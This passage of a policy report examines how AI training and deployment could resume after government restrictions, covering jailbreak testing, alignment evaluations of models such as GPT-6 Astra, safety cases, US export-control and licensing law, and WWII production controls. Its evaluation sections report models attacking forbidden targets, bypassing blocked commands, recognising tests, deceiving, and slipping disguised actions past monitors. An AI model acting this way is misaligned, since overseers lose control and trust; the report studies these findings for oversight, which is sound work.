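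Government testers have had similar results. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, but that every system could still be broken. A condition requiring unbreakable safeguards would probably never be met. A panel could instead require that breaking the safeguards take at least a set amount of money or expert time, and that the developer be able to respond quickly when someone does break them.

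### Alignment tests and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Safeguards against misuse do not help if the model itself exceeds its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Alignment tests give a model the opportunity to do this and examine how it behaves. OpenAI built its best-known test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, planting a second copy of the prize in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. The system card gives Sol's rate as 55.4%, while OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test.

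| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unauthorised outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious flag on simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the tests on blocked commands and warnings after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have trained on them. The improvement over Sol is consistent and is good evidence that Astra is less likely to exceed its authority in similar situations. But the zeros come from the narrower tests, and some failures remained in the broader ones. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to stress that a zero attack rate does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world,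 because the test used only two planted services. Even 3,000 clean runs with those two would provide little evidence about how Astra would treat a third service.

In a different scenario, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the task, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that the model stays within its limits, but they also suggest that clear instructions help a great deal.

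### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than in normal use. Researchers usually detect this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

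OpenAI tried to correct for the models' awareness of being tested by setting aside every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is reassuring, but the correction removes only awareness that the models put into words. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes. When their reasoning was of similar length, Astra followed instructions about its form 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol.

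Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's scenario might be simulated. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the 60 runs are weaker evidence of real danger. But AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI showed another model pairs of records, one real and one from its coding simulation, and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% that guessing would produce.

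### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

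The new model was better at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, which suggests that ordinary product improvements can undo a safety gain. Approval of one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, even within the same family, and a panel that lifts a restriction should name the exact version it judged. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the following version on 17 November.

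The decision also makes OpenAI's tests more credible, since a panel would learn nothing from a test that every model passes. But Jain's statement did not include a pass mark, so outsiders could not tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or by how much GPT-6 Astra passed.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026 and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

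A developer claiming that a model can return to training without breaking into outside systems could argue that the model lacks the skill to break in, that it would not use the skill, or that containment and monitoring would stop it. Astra's "Critical" rating rules out the first argument, so the case would depend on alignment and containment. If the developer writes this out, a panel can see which arguments to examine most closely.

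Multiplying the failure rates of two protections without checking that the test results apply to real use is a common error. Suppose, for illustration, that a model attempts a break-in on one task in 10,000 and monitoring misses one attempt in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected break-in per million tasks, but only if the monitor catches real attempts as reliably as it caught those in the tests. A model that hides its attempts would defeat both protections.

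OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and had a monitor read only the model's reasoning. The monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer, but a monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught them all. A sound safety case would therefore rely on a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions. It would also mention that, in a separate sabotage test, Astra got at least one disguised action past a monitor of this kind.

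A safety case cannot supply missing evidence, and its author chooses which objections to answer. A panel could ask a second team to write the case against restarting.

### Who should judge

The developer knows the most about the model because it has the weights, the training records and the model's full reasoning, and can run tens of thousands of tests. But it also makes money from a restart and usually sets its own pass mark. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both belong to the organisation under review.

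Government testers have no product to sell and can bring knowledge of threats that companies lack. The scenario from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uncovered behaviour that OpenAI's planted-target test had not. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But AISI had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how well monitors would catch the model during long tasks. A government may also have a stake in the result if it imposed the restriction. In the United States, that concern would apply to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that has tested Anthropic's safeguards.

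Independent evaluators can compare companies on equal terms. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. For the two models with the strongest safeguards, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. But evaluators are scarce and depend on developers for deeper access. The evaluator Apollo had three days with the model Astra and could see its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo could not see Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of an older model.

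Developers have the best access to their models, but also the strongest interest in finding that the conditions have been met. A panel could narrow the gap in access by requiring developers to give outside testers a minimum testing period, the model's full reasoning and earlier models for comparison. It would also need a rule for what happens when testers and developers disagree. OpenAI included AISI's findings in Astra's system card and released the model the same day. If the release had required AISI's agreement, the same evidence might have led to a different decision.

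## Legal powers, licences and approvals

Test results have legal consequences only if someone has the power to act on them. The UK AI Security Institute could report that Astra had gone outside its task, but it had no authority to delay the model's release. In the United States, Congress has passed no law specifically for halting AI training or withdrawing a model, so officials have relied on powers it created for trade, sanctions and military production. The power used to impose a restriction also determines who can lift it, whether officials have to explain their decisions and what a court may review.

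### Powers the US government can use

The government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can forbid companies to export sensitive goods, software and technology without a licence. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this through public rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions.

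Commerce can lift a letter's restrictions by granting a licence, exempting some users or withdrawing the letter. It did the last two in June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 restricted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formally withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that none of this appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

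Courts have a limited role. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law for challenging federal agencies, so a company can't challenge a decision just for being unreasonable. It can still argue that Commerce exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. A short restriction may well end before a judge rules on it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

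Even an unfinished lawsuit can put pressure on the government. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so a student named Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish his encryption program. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) describes how a federal judge ruled that code was speech, and President Clinton then moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list. An appeals panel later ruled for Bernstein too, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and regulators loosened the rules again before the rehearing finished.

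The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block transactions involving foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The emergency ends if the President terminates it or fails to renew it each year. Congress can also end it by a joint resolution, which the President can veto. The Act would do little to stop a US developer from training a model at home. It also exempts "informational materials" from control. Partly for this reason, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it an even weaker basis for the June order than export law. Courts also review how presidents use the Act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) reports.

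The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President give government orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might use it to reserve data centres for defensive work, which would leave less computing power for training. But Congress designed the Act to secure production, so it would be a weak legal basis for forbidding training. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. The Act's main powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

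A new statute could cover domestic training directly. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a permanent approval system would need one. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency must have clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Passing a statute would take longer than sending a letter, but the statute could state in advance who lifts a restriction and on what grounds. Even with a statute, open-weight models may be difficult to regulate. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only limited scope to regulate them.

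| Power | Who can end a restriction | Public reasons | What courts can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Commerce | Not required | Whether Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution |
| IEEPA | The President, or Congress by joint resolution | Required for the emergency itself | Whether the Act covers the measure, and constitutional claims |
| Defense Production Act | The President or the agency that gave the order | Required for some measures only | Whether the Act covers the order, and constitutional claims |
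| New statute | Whoever Congress names | Congress can require them | Whatever Congress provides for, and constitutional claims |

### Does export law cover a hosted model?

Commerce cited two legal grounds in its June letter to Anthropic. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for the second ground. But the order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, and the firm knows of no precedent for using the regulation that way.

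Whether export law applies depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

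Some answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Working code for a cyberattack could qualify. But Commerce named the two models in its letter rather than a category of answers, and it didn't identify any controlled items that the answers would help someone develop.

Access to hosted models is the hardest case to bring under export controls. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce would have to show that letting someone use a hosted model releases the model, although the user only sends prompts and receives answers, and never sees the weights or source code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export,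 and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce's best reply may be that access allows distillation, which can transfer some of the model's abilities. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. People can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreign national the program as a deemed export. A court might reject the comparison if distillation proved much easier than reconstruction. Under the published rules, the critics still have the better argument about access, though Commerce has a good one about weights.

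A developer with a good legal case may still prefer to negotiate, because a lawsuit can take months and customers may leave in the meantime. In June, the settlement terms were negotiated privately. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that, besides looking for security risks, Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The next company to receive such a letter would have no published standard to meet.

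### The June executive order and the secret framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer left waiting could not use it to demand a decision.

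The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out, although news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit the length of the partner stage, so a model could stay there indefinitely. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that nobody knows what happens if the government has not finished its tests after 30 days, or if it disagrees with the developer about how to fix a problem. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

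Officials finalised the detailed framework by the beginning of August but told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that the framework does not restrict open models after release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

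The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for documents on the US AI evaluation framework and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". In October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In early November, the White House declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

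### Voluntary review or de facto licensing?

People with very different politics have called this system de facto licensing, meaning that it is voluntary on paper but developers cannot refuse in practice. They include Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute and the progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The best evidence is what happened to Anthropic. By the government's account, officials asked the company to fix a flaw in Fable 5 or withdraw it, the company refused, and the export order followed.

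When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 two weeks later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. OpenAI accepted this, although Altman said it was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval.

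*White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) quotes a social media post in which the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models. The Atlantic Council cites an unnamed White House official who said the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours before turning to export controls. Someone familiar with the GPT-5.6 decision told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model's capabilities resembled those of Mythos, not because the government was becoming stricter in general. Altman called the process "productive" when OpenAI submitted Astra for review in September.

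Both accounts can be partly right. The executive order gives officials no power to block a release, but they had another power and had shown that they would use it. For models with strong hacking abilities, the arrangement in June therefore worked much like licensing. It is less clear whether it has worked that way since, because the order against Anthropic came before the framework existed and participation is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has since declined a review without being punished.

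Formal licensing would make a restriction easier to lift, because a licence has terms and a date, and an applicant can appeal against a refusal. An informal request may have none of these, so a developer may not know when the request has stopped applying.

### What to license

Congress could create a better procedure for the period after an emergency, when only some work is ready to resume. It would first have to decide what needs a licence.

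| Licence for | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | One review of security and management covers many projects | A well-run company can still produce a dangerous model |
| The training run | Officials can act before the model exists | Nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do |
| The model | Reviewers can test the finished system | The developer may already be using it internally |
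| The user | Valuable work can resume before general release | The developer must check identities, and officials choose who benefits |

Mark and Scher describe three US regulators that combine these approaches. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it, which would correspond to separate approvals for a training run and for deployment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a drug at several stages, so it can find problems before the final decision. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, a factory's ability to make copies. The factory approval matters less for AI, because copying a model is trivial.

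A licence that covers only release does not restrict training. When the government limited GPT-5.6, the commentator Andrew Curran argued that such a system widens the gap between public and internal models, because it slows releases while companies keep training at the same pace. If the emergency arose during training, as OpenAI's did in July, regulators would need to license the training run.

Licensing users has practical difficulties. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that a ban on foreign users could apply to people who log in directly and to every internal tool, automated agent or sales platform that sends requests to the model. Approving organisations that take responsibility for their own staff is probably easier than checking each person.

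A sensible combination for a transition would be a licence for each exact model version and class of users, plus a separate licence for the riskiest training runs. Developers would also need permission to make listed minor changes, because otherwise every security fix would require a new application.

### How to decide applications

Regulators can issue general licences, which cover anyone who meets published conditions, or decide each case individually. General licences are quick and treat rivals alike, and they suit activities whose risks are well understood. Individual decisions allow officials to consider unusual dangers, but they take more work and leave more room for favouritism. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could eventually publish a control on all models above stated technical thresholds, using the export-law category for newly controlled items. Developers could then see in advance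 whether they needed a licence.

The law must also settle what happens if officials miss their deadline. Approval by default protects applicants from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an office was short of staff. Refusal by default avoids that risk but lets officials block a model by doing nothing. The FDA uses both rules. A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after filing unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. AI regulators could similarly allow vetted users to access a hosted model by default, since the developer can withdraw access, but always require express approval before the weights are published.

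Fees would help pay for reviewers, as they do at the FDA, and would put the cost on the companies that benefit. The fee could rise with the compute used in training, since a flat fee that is trivial for a large developer would burden a small one. It should be the same whether or not the agency approves the application, so that the agency's funding does not depend on the applicants it approves.

Appeals and published reasons add work, but they allow others to correct mistakes and show later applicants what the agency expects. The US Constitution may also require them. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but not its weights. A licence for release could therefore count as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. They expect courts to accept such a licence if it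 has sufficient procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that officials must decide quickly and that a prompt court ruling must be available. An open-ended review by officials who never explain a refusal would be hard to defend under that standard.

### One application from filing to decision

The Atlantic Council suggests a division of work that could support such a procedure. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would evaluate models, and BIS would enforce restrictions only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would provide information about threats. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

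Suppose BIS has used such an order to suspend a hosted model made by Northgate, a fictional developer, after someone found a jailbreak that exposed the model's hacking capabilities. Twelve days later, Northgate applies to restore access for 200 operators of power grids and hospitals, and for the public. The published standard requires that experts find no universal jailbreak in 40 hours of work for access by vetted users, or in 200 hours for public release. BIS must decide within 40 days of filing.

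| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Northgate files the exact model version, a safety case, its test records and a list of proposed users |
| 3 | BIS confirms that the application is complete |
| 4 | CAISI gets access to the model and its full reasoning, and CISA sends information about current attacks |
| 16 | CAISI's experts find a universal jailbreak after nine hours |
| 18 | The emergency order is due to expire, and BIS renews it for 30 days on the strength of the new jailbreak |
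| 22 | Northgate submits a repaired classifier |
| 33 | CAISI reports that its experts found no universal jailbreak in 60 hours of new tests |
| 36 | BIS approves the 200 operators, refuses public release and publishes its reasons without the technical details of the attack |
| 37 | The operators regain access |
| 41 | Northgate appeals against the refusal |
| 47 | An independent panel upholds it but tells CAISI to complete the other 140 hours of testing by day 68 |

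If BIS had made no decision by day 40, the operators would have regained access automatically and the public would not.

The 30-day limit also creates a problem in this example. The renewed order expires on day 48, and by then the government has no new evidence of danger because the latest tests found none. Northgate could therefore release the model to everyone 20 days before CAISI finished the tests for public use. Congress could avoid this by keeping an order in force while an application or appeal is pending, up to a fixed maximum of perhaps 90 days. Without that maximum, officials could prolong an order by working slowly.

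### Objections to government approval

Favouritism is the most common worry. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or approves a company the President's family has invested in while blocking its rival. The administration's critics had reason to be suspicious in June, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish took the limits on GPT-5.6 as decent evidence that the government was not just targeting Anthropic.

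Officials could also use approval to extract unrelated concessions. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, fears that an administration could start with reasonable safety conditions and then control what models may express. A statute could permit only conditions that address dangers it names, and allow courts to strike down others. It would not stop every informal threat, but a company that received one could cite the law.

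Secrecy is justified for the test questions, but not for the whole procedure. Its supporters can reasonably say that published hacking tests would help attackers and might help developers train models to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes classified tests alongside a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that hiding the criteria defeats a main purpose of outside evaluation, which is to give the public a reason to trust a model. Secrecy may also reduce participation, since companies that officials have not briefed may hesitate to join the scheme.

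A licensing system could also entrench large companies. They can pay for lawyers and wait out long delays, and they know the officials who choose trusted partners. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the executive order calls for agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. OpenAI has said it wants mandatory evaluations for advanced systems, which could reflect concern about safety, an interest in keeping out competitors, or both. A high capability threshold would exempt most small developers, and general licences would spare others an individual application. Neither would help a new company trying to build a frontier model, so the agency might have to offer it free testing or legal help.

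A voluntary system would avoid some of these problems, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part. Under a mandatory system, the Atlantic Council notes, companies may disclose only what they must to CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a restriction. The duty to undergo review should therefore depend on facts that officials can establish themselves, such as a model's performance in government tests.

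### Powers in the European Union

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's supply in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, and Article 93 does not expressly allow the Commission to halt training.

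The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Anthropic, by contrast, had about 90 minutes to comply with the June order and received no detailed explanation.

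Article 93 does not set out steps for lifting a restriction, so European developers also lack a complete procedure. It does let the provider and the Commission formally settle a dispute before a restriction becomes necessary. The provider can offer specific safety measures, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic's commitments to the US government served a similar purpose, but they followed a private negotiation, and no comparable law governed how the government could accept or enforce them.

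## What restarts first, and what the end of wartime controls shows

A regulator that can license a restart still has to decide which work resumes first. There are five basic ways to set the order.

| Release | How it might work for AI | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | All training and deployment may resume on one date | It is simple and treats competitors alike | One mistake affects everything |
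| By sector | Hospitals and power companies regain access before advertisers | The most valuable uses return early | One general-purpose model serves every sector |
| By size | Training runs below a compute limit resume first | Inspectors can check it | A small run can be dangerous and a large one harmless |
| By risk | The least dangerous work resumes first | It follows the reason for the restriction | Someone has to judge the risk |
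| By individual permission | Officials decide project by project | They can consider the facts of each case | It is slow and leaves room for favouritism |

Regulators can combine these methods, for example by freeing all small training runs at once and deciding on large ones individually. The best-documented case of such a choice is the lifting of controls on American industry at the end of the Second World War, when officials used versions of all five methods within about two years. It is a poor analogy for AI in some respects.

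### How the wartime controls worked

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to direct American industry, which it did largely by restricting what firms could make. Limitation orders first capped and then banned the production of cars, trucks, refrigerators and many other durable goods. *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (Rockoff, 2016) dates the first of these orders to the summer of 1941, before the board existed. Conservation orders kept manufacturers from using scarce metals in some of the products they could still make.

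Banning refrigerators saved steel, but officials still had to decide who should get it. At first, they graded contracts by urgency, and manufacturers had to fill the highest grades first. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), this system broke down because officials did not want to be blamed for late deliveries, so they tended to give every contract the top grade, A-1. The government then split A-1 into ten levels and later added new grades above it.

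The Controlled Materials Plan addressed the problem by budgeting steel, copper and aluminium. Seven "claimant agencies", including the War Department, the Navy and the office for civilian supplies, estimated how much metal their programmes needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment, which the agency divided among its main contractors. Each contractor received an allotment number that worked like a ration ticket. The contractor passed the number to its suppliers, and it eventually reached the mill that filled the order. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July.

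For the last quarter of that year, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the board expected mills to produce. The board allotted 16.9 million. By limiting three metals, it also limited most of what factories made from them, so it did not have to approve individual products such as tanks and typewriters.

### Nelson's plan for a partial restart

Munitions output peaked in late 1943, and the military began to cut some of its orders. Factories that lost military work often could not return to civilian goods, because the limitation orders still forbade it. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) explains that officials feared local unemployment, bankruptcies among small firms and the loss of workers who might be needed again. The board had imposed the limits to meet war needs, and it also believed the law required it to relax any limit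 that no longer served them.

In June 1944 the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, announced a programme of four measures, which *Postlude to War*, part of an official history of the wartime government, lists:

- Manufacturers could use aluminium and magnesium in essential products where workers were available.
- They could build one working model of any product they planned to sell after the war.
- They could buy machine tools for civilian production.
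- The board's regional offices could permit individual factories to make restricted goods, a procedure called "spot authorization".

Under this programme, a firm could design a product and equip a factory before it had permission to produce in volume. Under the detailed rule on product models, issued in July, firms could build only as many as they needed for testing, could not take staff from war work and could not use the models to attract customers. A plant that wanted to spend more than $5,000 a month on them needed specific approval.

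The military objected that any visible return to civilian production would suggest the war was won and draw workers away from munitions plants. Gropman (1996) adds in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that some business leaders opposed the plan because they still had war contracts and did not want competitors to reach the civilian market first. Nelson answered that holding back every factory until its whole industry could convert was "a physical impossibility".

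James Byrnes, who headed the Office of War Mobilization, approved the plan but delayed spot authorization until 15 August and let local committees review each application. The Army still wanted Nelson out, and Roosevelt sent him on a mission to China. Nelson's successor, Julius Krug, kept the plan.

To get a spot authorization, a factory had to show that it had spare labour and equipment. The War Manpower Commission, which managed the supply of workers, also had to certify that war production did not need those workers. By 2 February 1945 the board had processed 6,593 applications and approved 4,989, about three-quarters. Establishments with fewer than 50 workers submitted 72% of the applications. Mattresses, metal office furniture and kitchen utensils were among the main products, partly because the factories that made them were generally unsuited to other military work.

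The fighting in Europe then proved harder than expected, and demand for munitions rose. On 1 December 1944 the board and the military announced stricter rules. The share of applications refused rose from 16% to 38% overall, from 25% to 58% in the areas with the worst labour shortages, and from 7% to 11% in the areas with the most spare labour. Time's *Civilian Supply* reported that the board would also withdraw some existing permits. The plan did not fully revive until spring 1945.

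The War Production Board concluded that the scheme had not taken labour from war production. The board was judging its own programme, but its claim is plausible because most of the work went to part-timers, staff idle between military jobs and people already making civilian goods. The scheme was also very small. The board authorised about $121 million of production for the last quarter of 1944, and factories made only a fraction of that. The scheme is informative mainly for its design. Each permit depended on a local test of whether labour was available, so officials could tighten the scheme sharply where shortages were worst without closing it elsewhere.

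### The rapid end of controls in 1945

Within days of Germany's surrender in May 1945, the board removed its limits on about 73 types of product. This let manufacturers look for materials, but these were still scarce, and few extra goods reached consumers that summer.

After Japan surrendered in August, the government lifted controls much faster. In *Executive Order 9599* (Truman Library), President Truman told agencies to remove controls "as rapidly as possible without endangering the stability of the economy". The day after the surrender, the government stopped controlling where people could work and ended rationing of petrol, fuel oil and processed foods. By the end of August the board had revoked several hundred orders and arranged to end the Controlled Materials Plan. The board closed on 3 November, and its successor, the Civilian Production Administration, kept about 60 orders in fields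 such as textiles and construction.

Some officials wanted to go more slowly. The Office of Price Administration expected trouble holding prices down if the limits on production disappeared, because buyers would bid against each other for scarce goods. Krug replied that the board's legal powers covered only war production, and that if controls were still useful in peacetime, some other agency should run them. That argument did not answer the warning about prices.

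The quick release worked well for most industries. Industrial production reached its low point in September, about 40% below its wartime rate, but Time reported that the head of the Civilian Production Administration saw few job losses outside the car industry. The government had prepared for both mass unemployment and inflation, and inflation was the larger problem.

### Two controls that officials wanted back

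Order L-41 restricted construction, and by 1945 it limited spending on a new house to $8,000. The government withdrew it on 15 October, although *Housing*, a contemporary article in Time, noted that nobody was sure when lifting it would be safe. Builders could now put up shops, theatres and hotels as well as homes, all of which needed the same scarce materials. The annual rate of private construction rose by more than a third between September and December, while millions of veterans were coming back and looking for homes.

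By early February 1946 Truman had partly restored the controls. In March the government stopped all "nonessential" construction and reserved building materials for veterans' housing. Time reported that builders would have to abandon about $14 billion of work, though they could finish projects where they had already poured concrete or laid bricks. In May Congress passed the *Veterans' Emergency Housing Act of 1946* to speed up the production and allocation of materials.

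By then the government had dismantled much of the administrative system it needed. The Civilian Production Administration closed its field offices on 31 December 1945, according to its *Product & Priorities, Supp. 3* (1945). Its *Product & Priorities, Supp. 12* (1946) announced that it was reopening regional and district offices to handle construction.

In December 1946, President Truman said that by the end of the year builders would have started a million homes and completed 700,000 (Truman Library, 1946). He partly credited the public for putting off several hundred thousand other projects. He had an interest in praising his own programme, and nobody can say how many of the homes builders would have started without it.

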